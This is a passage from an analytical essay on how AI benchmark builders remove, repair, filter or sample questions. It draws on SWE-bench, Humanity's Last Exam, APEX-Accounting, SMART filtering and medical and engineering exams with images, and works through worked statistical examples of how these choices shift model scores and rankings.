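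*Section 6*, a summary of the capabilities chapter in Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, provides some evidence on the other side. It reports that the model's SWE-bench results held up under aggressive filtering for memorised solutions. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 gives only the overall score on SWE-bench Verified, so it does not show how much of the 96.0% came from inference rather than memory.

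Both explanations support removing the tasks, because under either one the tasks favour a model that reproduces the developers' choices over one that writes an equally good but different fix. In the formula for wrong keys, this advantage is m, the credit a model earns by agreeing with a faulty grader. The 82 tasks cap every model's score, but the more serious problem is that they raise some models' scores for a reason unrelated to solving the task as described.

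Removing the 82 tasks would have little effect on Claude Opus 5's score. Its average on the other 418 must be between 95.2% and 100%, so its score would fall by less than one point or rise by at most four. The effect could be much larger for a model that fails most of the 82. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 no longer includes it.

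### The trouble with checking only failures

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks for its audit because o3 had trouble with them, so the selection depended on the model's results. Reviewing failures uncovers tests that reject correct solutions, but it is bad at finding tests that accept incorrect ones, because a model that benefits from a lax test appears to have succeeded. Nobody re-examined the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. The true share of defective tasks in the benchmark is therefore at least 16.4% and could be considerably higher.

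Removing only the defects found this way also favours the model whose failures guided the search. A model that solved exactly those 362 tasks would rise from 72.4% to 86.6% if the 82 were removed. But if o3 guessed the right function name in some other badly designed task and a rival did not, that task stays in the benchmark and the rival still loses a mark for it.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, five have tests so strict that every solution fails, and five have tests so lax that every solution passes. A strong model can really solve 80% of the tasks of each kind, and a weak model 20%.

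| | Real ability | All 100 tasks | Strict five removed | All ten removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 80% | 77% | 81.1% | 80% |
| Weak model | 20% | 23% | 24.2% | 20% |

Removing only the strict tasks brings the strong model's score closer to its real ability, although the score is now slightly too high. The weak model's score was already too high and rises further. A one-sided audit can therefore make a benchmark more accurate for leading models but less accurate for the rest.

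Anthropic also looked for defects by reviewing failed attempts on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The hidden tests had rejected some solutions that Anthropic considered equally valid or more rigorous, such as ones that validated their inputs. Anthropic left the official scoring unchanged and explained the problem in a note. This avoids the favouritism that removing the tasks would have introduced, but readers cannot tell how many points the model lost because of the faulty tests.

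OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and its next audit checked that benchmark for errors in both directions. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter screened all 731 public tasks, using the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task, and AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed the same tasks separately. The engineers judged 249 of the 731 tasks broken (34.1%), and the agent review put the number at 200 (27.4%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates OpenAI's post to 8 July 2026.

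Lax tests were a substantial part of the problem. They were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. An audit of failures alone would have missed many of these. The difference between the two figures suggests that lax tests are hard to identify, even for reviewers looking for them.

As with SWE-bench Verified, some of the tasks that the engineers judged broken could still be solved. If models could pass none of the broken tasks except those with lax tests, the highest possible score would be about 75%, but the best model had already reached 80.3%.

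A builder can sometimes identify defective questions without relying on models' failures or reviewers' opinions. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, and the result is then run through hidden tests. Before scoring its models, Anthropic ran the original programs through their own tests. It excluded 34 of the 200 tasks because the original passed fewer than 90% of the tests, and in the other 166 it counted only the tests that the original passed. When the original program fails a test, that is good evidence that the test is faulty. This rule doesn't depend on any model's results, and anyone with the materials can repeat it. It cannot detect tests that are too lax, though, because the original program would pass those too.

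### Repairing or flagging a question instead

Unlike removal, repair fixes a defect without changing the number of questions or the balance of topics. Yeadon and colleagues corrected the reference answers for 14 of the 79 questions they used. Anthropic had experts rewrite 31 of the 71 problem statements in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, because of ambiguities, missing information or typographical errors. Deleting those 31 would have removed 44% of the benchmark. But Anthropic describes the corrected version as internal, and a score on it is not comparable with another laboratory's score on the original.

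Rewriting questions can also introduce defects. MMLU-Pro made MMLU harder by adding wrong options written by a language model. According to Balepur and colleagues' judges, the share of questions in which a supposedly wrong option was correct rose from 10% to 22%. In one question, the right answer is "zero" and an added option is "does not change", which means the same thing. Balepur and colleagues also asked three models to correct the writing flaws in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share of questions with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the questions gained a new flaw.

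Supporters of full inclusion can propose instead to keep defective questions, flag them, and report scores both with and without them. Nobody then has to trust the benchmark builder's judgement about what to delete. If the models rank in the same order either way, someone choosing between them can ignore disputes about the flags. OpenAI made something like this possible in 2024 by publishing the reviewers' ratings for all 1,699 tasks, including those it discarded. An outsider who thinks the filter was too strict can restore the tasks that only one reviewer objected to and run models on them.

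Defenders of removal have a good argument against publishing scores both with and without a question when it is certainly defective. If the answer key lists five as the sum of two and two, the score that includes the question is less accurate, and publishing it next to the better one adds nothing. Most readers will also see only one of the two scores. A laboratory that can choose between them has an incentive to advertise the higher one, which brings back the freedom to choose that full inclusion was meant to remove. And a developer who uses a benchmark to make decisions must eventually act on one of the scores. OpenAI used SWE-bench to help judge whether a model had reached a level of autonomy that it considered risky, and in 2024 it worried that impossible tasks were making models look less capable than they were.

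Reporting two scores makes more sense when competent reviewers disagree about which questions are defective, as they often do. On SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers counted 49 more broken tasks than the agent review did. Removing either set would produce a "clean" score, and the two scores could differ by several points. Benito and colleagues did not have this problem when they reported two sets of results for the Spanish medical exam, because the ministry had already decided which questions to set apart.

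## The case for choosing harder or more informative questions

A question with clear wording and a correct answer key is still useless for comparing models if all of them get it right. Claude Fable 5 scored 100% on three of the six exams in JFinBench, so no later model can beat it on those three. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models by combining several benchmarks into one index, dropped the science benchmark GPQA Diamond in September because models had saturated it. In October, it replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a refined version of 1,000 questions and deleted saturated questions from its own knowledge test. It also adopted a 40-question "hard subset" of a new version of the physics benchmark CritPt.

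Some builders choose harder questions to leave room for scores to improve. Others want to save money, so they look for a small set of questions that gives nearly the same result as the whole benchmark. These aims can require different questions, because the hardest questions may not best predict a model's overall score.

### What easy questions contribute

On a hypothetical exam of 1,000 questions, two models always get the same 800 right. On each of the other 200, model A has a 60% chance of being right and model B a 50% chance. The standard error in the table is the typical amount by which luck shifts the gap between their scores, assuming their answers are independent.

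| Questions used | Model A | Model B | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 92% | 90% | 2 points | 1.0 |
| Only the 200 hard ones | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 4.9 |
| 1,000 equally hard ones | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 2.2 |

Dropping the 800 easy questions makes the gap five times as wide, but the standard error grows by the same factor. A's lead is about twice the standard error either way, so the two tests are equally good at telling the models apart, but the shorter one costs a fifth as much to run. To separate the models more reliably, the builder has to find more hard questions, as in the last row, where the lead is 4.5 times the standard error.

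### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues commissioned new hard questions instead of pruning an old exam. They built Humanity's Last Exam in four steps:

1. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions and submitted them through a system that logged more than 70,000 attempts.
2. Filter models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried each question. If it required an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. If it was multiple choice, all but one had to. About 13,000 questions passed.
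3. Reviewers with graduate degrees scored these questions against a rubric and helped the contributors to improve them. The organisers and a second group of experts then chose 2,700 for release and kept others private.
4. After release, the team removed errors that readers had reported and questions that were easy to look up. They replaced some of these from a reserve pool, leaving 2,500.

The rule for multiple choice is looser because a model can guess. If six models each picked at random from five options, at least one would be right 74% of the time. Phan and colleagues also describe this rule as allowing the models no more than chance accuracy.

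The last step was a second check against models. When a model answered a question correctly with web search but incorrectly without it, a person examined the question and removed it if the answer was easy to find online.

In early 2025 the best score on the full set was 8%. By late November 2026 the best score on the benchmark's own leaderboard was 54.8%, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. A test on which every model scored above 90% in early 2025 could not have shown a rise this large.

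The scores from 2025 are a poor measure of the models' knowledge at the time. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores were low "partially by design". About 57,000 of the 70,000 attempts failed the model check, so the filter models together handled around four-fifths of the experts' attempts. No single model would have scored 80%, because one correct model was enough to reject an exact-answer question and contributors could revise a question and try again. But an 8% score on the surviving questions does not mean that models could answer only 8% of the hard questions experts think of.

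Yeadon and colleagues found that some of the reference answers are wrong, so headroom also runs out before scores reach 100%. The Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the exam, now maintains a version called HLE-Rolling for when models reach this "noise ceiling". Phan and colleagues explain that it corrects errors and replaces some easy questions with harder ones from the private set.

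### APEX-Accounting

Builders can also apply a difficulty filter to tasks they have already collected. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of bookkeeping work that the company Mercor built with accounting experts. Mercor had little reason to use professional exams, since GPT-4 had averaged 85.1% across four accounting certifications in 2023. Each task is set in a "world", a simulated company with its own ledgers, spreadsheets and documents.

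The experts wrote 599 candidate tasks, but leading models did consistently well, "leaving little headroom to separate them". Benchek and colleagues therefore ran three filter models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They considered only worlds with at least 16 approved tasks, averaged the models' scores on the 16 hardest tasks in each, and kept the 10 worlds with the lowest averages. The benchmark has 160 tasks, 16 from each world.

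Models score far from the maximum on these tasks. The best of the nine models, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria, and the worst, Qwen3.5-397B, met 24.4%. Scores differed significantly in 34 of the 36 pairs of models. Partial credit helped to separate them, because on 93 of the 160 tasks, no model reached a full solution in any attempt. Under all-or-nothing marking, those tasks would have been as useless for ranking as tasks that every model solves.

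Agentic tasks are expensive to run, which is another reason to drop the easy ones. In an experiment with a limit of $50 per task, runs of Claude Fable 5 cost an average of $32.36 each. At that rate, running the 160 tasks once costs about $5,200, and running all 599 would cost about $19,400, although the easier tasks would probably cost less. Each model attempted every task eight times for the leaderboard, but its main score is the average of only three of those attempts.

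Benchek and colleagues concede that the filter may have lowered the scores of the three filter models and their relatives. They doubt that it determined the ranking, because Claude Fable 5, the successor to Claude Opus 4.8, came first and GPT-5.6 Sol, the successor to GPT-5.5, came third. This is weak evidence, since Claude Fable 5 might have led by more without the filter.

Benchek and colleagues also removed 24 tasks that lacked necessary information, in which the model was supposed to ask for clarification or decline. These tasks would have required a person to take part in the test. They acknowledge that real accountants constantly have to judge when to ask a question, so the benchmark leaves out an important part of the job.

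### Item response theory

Questions that no model can answer and questions that every model can answer are equally useless for ranking. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of human abilities, developed item response theory to work out which questions are most useful in between. In a common version, a test-taker with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

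Here b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of being right. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises as ability increases. Researchers estimate both from many test-takers' answers. The amount of information that the question provides about a test-taker's ability is

I = a²P(1 − P)

Information is greatest when P is 50%, where a question with a = 1 gives 0.25. If the question is three units too easy for a model, P is 95% and the information is only 0.045. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so 100 well-matched questions give a standard error of 0.2. Reaching the same standard error would take about 550 questions that are three units too easy, or 550 that are three units too hard.

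Discrimination can matter more than difficulty. Doubling a question's discrimination (a) quadruples the information it provides if the probability of a correct answer (P) stays the same. A moderately hard question that good models reliably get right and weaker ones miss can therefore provide as much information as several harder ones. If a is negative, better models do worse on the question, and the answer key may be wrong.

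Item response theory can also put models that answered different questions on one scale if the questions' difficulties are already known. But this version assumes that a single ability explains all the answers. A model that is good with text and poor with diagrams has at least two relevant abilities. If most of the models used to estimate a and b were equally good at both, the estimates would not show how badly this model would do on the diagrams.

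### SMART filtering

Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, use simpler rules to shrink existing multiple-choice benchmarks. With seven open-weight filter models, they remove three kinds of question:

- Easy questions, which all seven models answer correctly with more than 80% confidence. A random tenth of these stay in.
- Contaminated questions, for which all seven models choose the right option with more than 80% confidence even when they see only the options. This suggests that the question was in their training data.
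- Near-duplicates. Software represents the meaning of each question as a list of numbers and groups questions whose numbers are very close. Half of each group, chosen at random, goes.

They also delete exact copies and any section that differs greatly in form from the rest, such as MMLU's questions about moral scenarios.

Gupta and colleagues then compared the rankings of 29 models before and after filtering. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other.

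| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Removed | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 3,530 | 1,097 | 69% | 0.951 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 14,042 | 8,000 | 43% | 0.978 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1,221 | 802 | 34% | 0.965 |

The 29 models form 406 pairs, and a τ of 0.951 means that about 10 pairs changed order. Filtering lowered the scores and spread them out. On ARC, it widened the range among six of the strongest models from 2.3 points to 6.8. As in the hypothetical exam above, a wider range does not by itself make the ranking more reliable.

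As an outside check, Gupta and colleagues correlated the scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. They did the same for scores from random subsets and from an earlier method by Rodriguez and colleagues, which selects questions by difficulty and discrimination, as item response theory recommends.

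| Benchmark | All questions | SMART filtering | Difficulty and discrimination | Random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.783 | 0.845 | 0.784 | 0.774 |
| MMLU | 0.764 | 0.776 | 0.766 | 0.767 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.666 | 0.660 | 0.658 | 0.659 |

SMART filtering clearly improved the match with people's votes only on ARC. The other differences are about 0.01 or less, which is too small to mean much with 29 models. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, choosing questions at random would have saved as much money and matched the votes about as well.

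The filter also changed what the benchmarks test. It removed 73% of MMLU's questions on high-school government and politics but only 4% of those on abstract algebra. As a result, abstract algebra has about 1.7 times its former weight in the filtered benchmark, while government and politics has about half its former weight.

Filtering out easy questions also raises the proportion of faulty questions. Seven models will rarely all give the same wrong answer as the key, so the filter leaves most wrongly keyed questions in place. If 5% of the keys in ARC were wrong and all of those questions stayed in, they would make up 16% of the filtered version. Gupta and colleagues tried to detect and remove wrong keys, without satisfactory results, and they warn that the proportion of errors may rise.

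### Whether a chosen subset works for newer models

Filters for easy questions go out of date quickly, because builders choose questions using the models available at the time, while people mostly want to test newer ones. All seven of Gupta and colleagues' filter models confidently answered 55% of ARC-Challenge, the section of ARC that is supposed to be hard. Gupta and colleagues plan to repeat the filtering as models improve. Each repetition restores some headroom but makes new scores incomparable with old ones. Artificial Analysis faced the same dilemma in 2026 and delayed changes to its index to keep it stable while several major models came out.

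A subset chosen for prediction has a different weakness. It relies on patterns in earlier models' results, such as the tendency of models that do well on one question to do well on another, and these patterns may not hold for a new model. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, tested this with whole benchmarks instead of individual questions. The method runs a new model on a few benchmarks, then predicts its scores on the others from the correlations among earlier models' scores.

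Such predictions are possible because a model that is weak in one subject tends to be weak in the others. Smola collected the results of 5,452 models on MMLU's 57 subjects and found that two underlying dimensions accounted for 90% of the variation.

Smola compared several ways of choosing which benchmarks to run. One, called facility location, matches every benchmark with its best stand-in among those chosen and looks for the set with the strongest matches overall. Another maximises entropy, a measure of how uncertain the chosen scores are jointly, so it favours benchmarks whose results are hard to predict from the rest.

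Suppose there are three nearly identical chemistry tests and one unusual test that correlates with none of the others. Facility location picks a chemistry test early because that test can stand in for the other two. Entropy soon picks the unusual test, which doesn't help predict scores on any other test. Across 11 collections of results, facility location was never significantly worse than entropy and was often significantly better. It also remained at or near the top when Smola tested the methods on models released after the tests were selected.

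This supports choosing representative tests over surprising ones, including for newer models. By the same reasoning, the hardest question in an exam may be a bad choice for predicting the total score. But Smola mainly compares selection methods, and one method can be more accurate than the others without being accurate enough to rank two leading models. Much of the correlation in these collections comes from the large differences between weak and strong models. The few best models differ much less, so the predictions are less useful for comparing them.

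### Random subsets

A builder can also save money without choosing the questions at all, by drawing them at random. A random subset is unbiased even though it is incomplete. On average over many draws, a model does as well on the questions kept as on those left out, so the expected error, f(K − O), is zero. Any one draw will still be somewhat too easy or too hard, but the likely size of the error is known. For n questions drawn from an exam of N, on which the model's full score is p, the standard error is

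√[p(1 − p)/n] × √[(N − n)/(N − 1)]

The second factor, the finite-population correction, falls to zero as n approaches N, because there is nothing to estimate once the model has answered every question. For 100 questions drawn from 1,000 and a model that would score 80% on all 1,000, the first factor is 0.04 and the second is 0.949, so the standard error is 3.8 percentage points. About 95% of draws would give a score within 7.4 points of 80%.

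| Questions drawn from 1,000 | Standard error at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8 points |
| 250 | 2.2 points |
| 500 | 1.3 points |
| 900 | 0.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0 |

A random omission usually does much less harm than a systematic one of the same size. In the first section's hypothetical 100-question exam, leaving out the 20 questions with diagrams raised model A's score by 10 points. Leaving out 20 questions at random would typically have changed it by about 2.3 points.

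Random sampling removes a larger share of the questions from a large benchmark than from a small one. At 80% accuracy, a standard error of one point requires about 620 questions from an exam of 1,000, but only about 1,440 of the 14,042 in MMLU. If Gupta and colleagues had kept 8,000 MMLU questions at random, each model's score would typically have been within about 0.3 points of its full score. The filter they used instead lowered the score of the best model in their main comparison, Qwen2-72B, from 84.1% to 74.3%.

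Small random subsets are much less useful for ranking similar models, even if both models answer the same questions. Suppose model A scores 82% on a 1,000-question exam and model B scores 80%, with A alone right on 6% of the questions and B alone right on 4%. On a random 100 of those questions, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 3.0 points, and B would come out ahead in about one draw in five. If each model answered a separate random set of 100, the standard error would rise to about 5.3 points.

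Random sampling can be combined with a preference for hard questions. Survey statisticians often sample some groups more heavily than others and then weight the answers to correct for it. A benchmark builder could keep all 400 hard questions from an exam of 1,000, draw 60 of the 600 easy ones at random, and count each of those 60 ten times. For a model that gets 60% of the hard questions and 99% of the easy ones right, the weighted score would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, compared with about 1.3 for a simple random sample of 460 questions. The easy questions would also show whether a new model had begun to fail on them. Gupta and colleagues keep a random tenth of their easy questions partly for this reason, but they count each one only once, so their result does not estimate the score on the full set of questions.

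Random selection prevents bias only if the builder keeps every question drawn. Someone who can redraw after seeing the results can choose the sample that favours a particular model. If the sample includes a question with a diagram, the builder has to convert it, because dropping it would bring back the bias. However, converting 100 questions carefully takes less work than converting 1,000.

### Comparison with human candidates

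Builders who keep only hard questions can no longer use the exam's pass mark, because a pass mark of 70% on the whole paper doesn't show what a passing candidate would score on the hardest fifth. They can still compare a model with people if they have human results for each question, as Benito and colleagues did in Spain. But the comparison will disadvantage the model, because the questions were chosen for being hard for models, and people often find different questions hard.

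A model's score on a random subset of an exam can still be compared with human totals, within a margin of error. A model that scores 80% on 100 questions from an exam of 1,000 has almost certainly passed if the pass mark is 70%, but may have failed if it is 75%. Rules that require a minimum score in every topic are harder to apply. If a model would score 70% on all 100 questions in a topic, its score on a random 10 of them has a standard error of about 14 points, so it could easily fall below a minimum of 60%. Predicting a score from other benchmarks has the further disadvantage of giving the model credit for questions it never answered.

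To check for faulty tasks in APEX-Accounting, Benchek and colleagues gave 20 tasks to accounting experts who had not seen them before. The experts' answers agreed with the reference answers on 273 of 276 grading criteria, or 98.9%, while Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the criteria across the whole benchmark. Experts are clearly much better than the best model on these tasks, but the gap would probably be much smaller across all 599 candidate tasks, because the benchmark contains the ones on which models did worst.

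## When questions are left out because a system cannot read or run them

The people running a benchmark sometimes leave out questions only because their system cannot handle them, regardless of how sound or hard the questions are. A text-only model cannot process a circuit diagram, and a laboratory's servers may be unable to run a software test that needs an internet connection. These omissions are usually made without regard to models' results, but they can still affect which model ranks first.

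### Iranian exams without their figures

Iran's doctoral entrance exams in electrical and computer engineering contain many circuit diagrams, waveforms and block diagrams. Of the 433 questions that Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad used from the 2024 and 2025 exams, 171 depend on a figure. Each model answered every question once in Persian and once in English, and received any figure as an image. The table combines the results from both languages, and its last column shows how much each score would rise if a benchmark left out the questions with figures.

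| Model | All 433 questions | 262 text questions | 171 figure questions | Rise without figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 84.4% | 73.1% | 4.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 82.8% | 71.6% | 4.4 points |
| Grok 4 | 71.7% | 82.1% | 55.8% | 10.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.2% | 82.8% | 53.5% | 11.6 points |

A text-only benchmark would have made the four models look almost equal. GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have shrunk from 8.7 points to 1.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came last on the full set, a statistically significant 7.2 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two would have tied for second place on the text questions, where each got 434 of 524 answers right.

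GPT-5 would still have come first, but not by a meaningful margin. It also led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.5 points on the full set, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.4 to 4.3 points. A lead of that size on only 262 questions would be even less certain.

Leaving out the figures would also have changed the subject matter. Figures appear in 61% of the electrical engineering questions but only 23% of the computer engineering ones. All 38 electronics questions have one, so that topic would have disappeared, and electrical engineering's share of the benchmark would have fallen from 43% to 28%. GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 was very different in the two subjects:

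| GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All questions | Text questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical engineering | 17.2 points | 6.8 points |
| Computer engineering | 2.2 points | −0.5 points |
| Both | 8.7 points | 1.5 points |

In computer engineering, leaving out the non-text questions would have changed which model ranked first. GPT-5 scored highest on the full set, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on the text questions. Claude's lead was only two answers out of 378, which is effectively a tie.

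Survey statisticians often correct for missing respondents by giving more weight to similar people who did reply. A benchmark builder could likewise give the electrical engineering text questions more weight, to restore that subject's original 43% share. GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 would then be 2.6 points, still far from 8.7. Weighting by subject fails here because most of the difference between the models is in how they do on questions with figures, which the text questions don't measure.

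Best-case and worst-case bounds don't help much either when so many questions are missing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's text score alone only places its full score between 50.1% and 89.6%. Narrowing that range would require its results on at least some of the figure questions.

Bounds are more useful for the seven ambiguous questions that Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad removed before testing. Those questions could reverse a lead of at most 1.6 points, which is slightly more than GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro but much less than either model's lead over the other two models.

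The experiment has several weaknesses. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad accessed all four models in October 2025 through one website, Perplexity, which does not show the exact model version, system prompt or sampling settings. They left its web search on, and the exams and answer keys were already public. Web search may have raised the text scores more than the figure scores, because a written question is easier to look up than a circuit diagram. Perplexity may also have processed images in a way that helped some models more than others.

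Each model answered each question only once in each language. Individual answers were unstable, and models got between 14% and 20% of questions right in one language but wrong in the other. This instability is unlikely to explain GPT-5's 8.7-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a confidence interval of 5.2 to 12.0 points. All four models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may show a smaller gap between text questions and questions with figures.

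A company that will send a model only text could reasonably prefer the text-only ranking, but it misleads readers who take it as a result for the whole exam.

### Medical questions that models can answer without the image

A low score on questions with figures does not prove that a model failed to read the figures, because those questions may also cover harder material. One way to check is to give the model the same questions without the images.

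*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on questions from Spain's entrance exam for medical specialists, the same exam that Benito and colleagues used. The test included 171 questions with clinical images from the 2019 to 2025 editions. The models were Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, and MedGemma-27B, a version of it with further medical training. Each model answered every question with the correct image, with no image and with an image from a different question.

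| Image shown | Gemma-3-27B | MedGemma-27B |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 67.8% | 62.6% |
| None | 69.6% | 64.9% |
| One from another question | 67.3% | 63.2% |

Showing the models the correct image made no measurable difference to their accuracy. The confidence intervals are consistent with a benefit of at most about three points. The correct image changed between 13% and 20% of the models' answers, but about as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

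There are two likely reasons. The text alone was often enough to answer a question, since each model answered more than half of the questions correctly in all three conditions. The models may also be bad at interpreting medical images. Both models are small enough to run on a single workstation graphics card, and they had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. A model with better vision might have gained from the images on questions where the text was not enough.

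The Spanish result is therefore compatible with the Iranian one. A clinical question usually describes the patient's age, symptoms and test results in words, and the image often adds little. In a circuit question, the diagram may be the only place that shows how the components are connected.

Although seeing the images made no difference, the Spanish image questions were still harder than the others. Based on the published totals, Gemma-3-27B answered roughly 77% of the other questions correctly and MedGemma-27B roughly 75%. Dropping the image questions would therefore have raised each model's score by about one point and hardly changed the gap between them.

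*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) reports a related check on many more models. The researchers gave 1,273 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical exam questions, to 28 model configurations as text only. Fifteen were ordinary language models. The other 13 were decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each instead of writing an answer. Some of the questions appear to refer to an image that no model saw. Freyer and colleagues kept these in their main results, then recalculated the scores without 108 questions they had flagged as possibly missing an image.

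Every score changed by between −0.04 and +1.08 points. The table shows three of the models. The last column follows from the other two.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | Without the 108 | Right answers on the 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low reasoning effort | 96.86% | 96.91% | 104 |
| GPT-6 Luna, as a decision model | 89.08% | 89.36% | 93 |
| JEV, a decision model | 88.30% | 89.10% | 86 |

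GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest score of all 28 and answered 96% of the flagged questions correctly without an image, so leaving them out barely changed its score. Leaving them out had a larger effect on the comparison between Luna and JEV. Luna answered ten more questions correctly than JEV, and the 108 flagged questions accounted for seven of those ten. Removing them, less than a tenth of all questions, cut Luna's lead from 0.8 points to 0.3, although neither lead is statistically significant.

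Removing the 108 questions could not have changed the gap between any two of the 28 configurations by more than about 1.1 points. Scores ranged from 67.7% to 96.9%, and only configurations within about 1.1 points of each other could have switched rank.

This is weaker evidence than the Spanish experiment about whether models need the images. Freyer and colleagues flagged the questions after seeing the results and did not check whether each one needed an image. MedQA is also public, so a model may have memorised some answers that it could not have worked out from the text.

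### Keeping the question without the image

Many medical questions that include images can be answered from the text alone, so a benchmark builder doesn't have to drop them when a model cannot read images. The builder can give the model only the text and mark its answer as usual. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues did this for two text-only Qwen models on 1,552 questions from eight editions of the Spanish exam. Qwen3-14B answered 75.6% correctly, almost the same as Gemma-3-27B's 75.8%.

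Benito and colleagues left out 24 image questions when they scored o1 at 92.6%, and counting those as wrong would lower the score to 81.5%. If o1 had answered them from the text alone and done as well as Gemma-3-27B did without images, it would have scored about 90% on the full exam. That is probably a better estimate of o1's full-exam score than either 92.6% or 81.5%.

The exam's marking scheme also favours answering. A right answer earns three marks, a wrong answer loses one, and a blank earns nothing. Answering therefore raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above 25%, the rate for random guessing among four options. At Gemma-3-27B's 69.6% accuracy without images, each answer earns 1.8 marks on average.

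Leaving the image questions blank could lower a model's national ranking by many places. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues estimated that Gemma-3-27B would have ranked about 1,628th in the 2023 exam, with a net score of 142.7 (right answers minus a third of wrong answers). An edition has about 24 image questions on average, and leaving them all blank would reduce the model's net score by about 14 points, to about 129. MedGemma-27B had a slightly higher net score than that, 130.7, and its estimated rank was 3,029th.

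Some questions cannot be answered from their text alone. If a question asks for the voltage across a resistor in a circuit that the model cannot see, a correct answer is mostly luck. Builders can check how often this happens by testing a model that reads images well, with and without the images. If its accuracy falls sharply without them, text-only models' scores on those questions are a poor measure of subject knowledge, and builders should report them separately.

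### GPT-5's 23 missing software tasks

OpenAI and Anthropic announced scores on SWE-bench Verified in the same week of August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports 74.9% for GPT-5, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reports 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5's score was 0.4 points higher, but OpenAI omitted 23 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic used them all, as Anthropic pointed out in its announcement.

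OpenAI explained that the solutions to the 23 tasks "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure". It also published the name of every omitted task. The tasks come from eight of the benchmark's 12 software projects, and seven are from the plotting library Matplotlib.

A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks means that GPT-5 solved about 357. Its score on all 500 would depend on how many of the other 23 it could solve:

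| Missing tasks solved | GPT-5's score on all 500 |
|---|---|
| None | 71.5% |
| 15 | 74.5%, level with Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 17, about the same rate as on the other 477 | 74.9% |
| All 23 | 76.1% |

GPT-5 therefore needed to solve about 15 of the 23 missing tasks, or 65%, to tie with Claude Opus 4.1. It solved a higher share of the other tasks, so it would probably have stayed slightly ahead if the missing ones were of ordinary difficulty.

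Some indirect evidence suggests that the 23 tasks OpenAI left out were about as difficult as the rest. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out its own 16 excluded tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%. GPT-5 Mini must therefore have solved about 10 of the 16, close to its usual rate. However, Epoch AI's 16 tasks may not be among OpenAI's 23, and the larger GPT-5 may have failed different tasks.

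Comparing both models on OpenAI's 477 tasks leaves the same uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.1 could have scored anywhere from 73.3% to 78.1% on them, depending on how many of the 23 omitted tasks it solved. Anthropic ran every task, so it could calculate the exact score from its own results.

Even if both laboratories had run all 500 tasks, a lead of 0.4 points would be only two tasks. The laboratories also used different prompts and tools, which can affect scores more than the missing tasks do. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Benchmark* tested GPT-5 on all 500 tasks with a standard set of tools and reported a score of 68.8%, which is 6.1 points below OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's figure would still be higher if the 23 missing tasks were counted as failures.

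Two independent comparisons of GPT-5 with an older Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4, also gave different results. In Vals AI's test, GPT-5 led by 3.8 points. The benchmark's developers (SWE-bench, 2025) found the two models about equal when GPT-5 used medium reasoning effort, with Claude Opus 4 ahead of both. Neither comparison included Claude Opus 4.1, so they don't show which of the two August announcements described the better model.

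### How much a few missing tasks can matter

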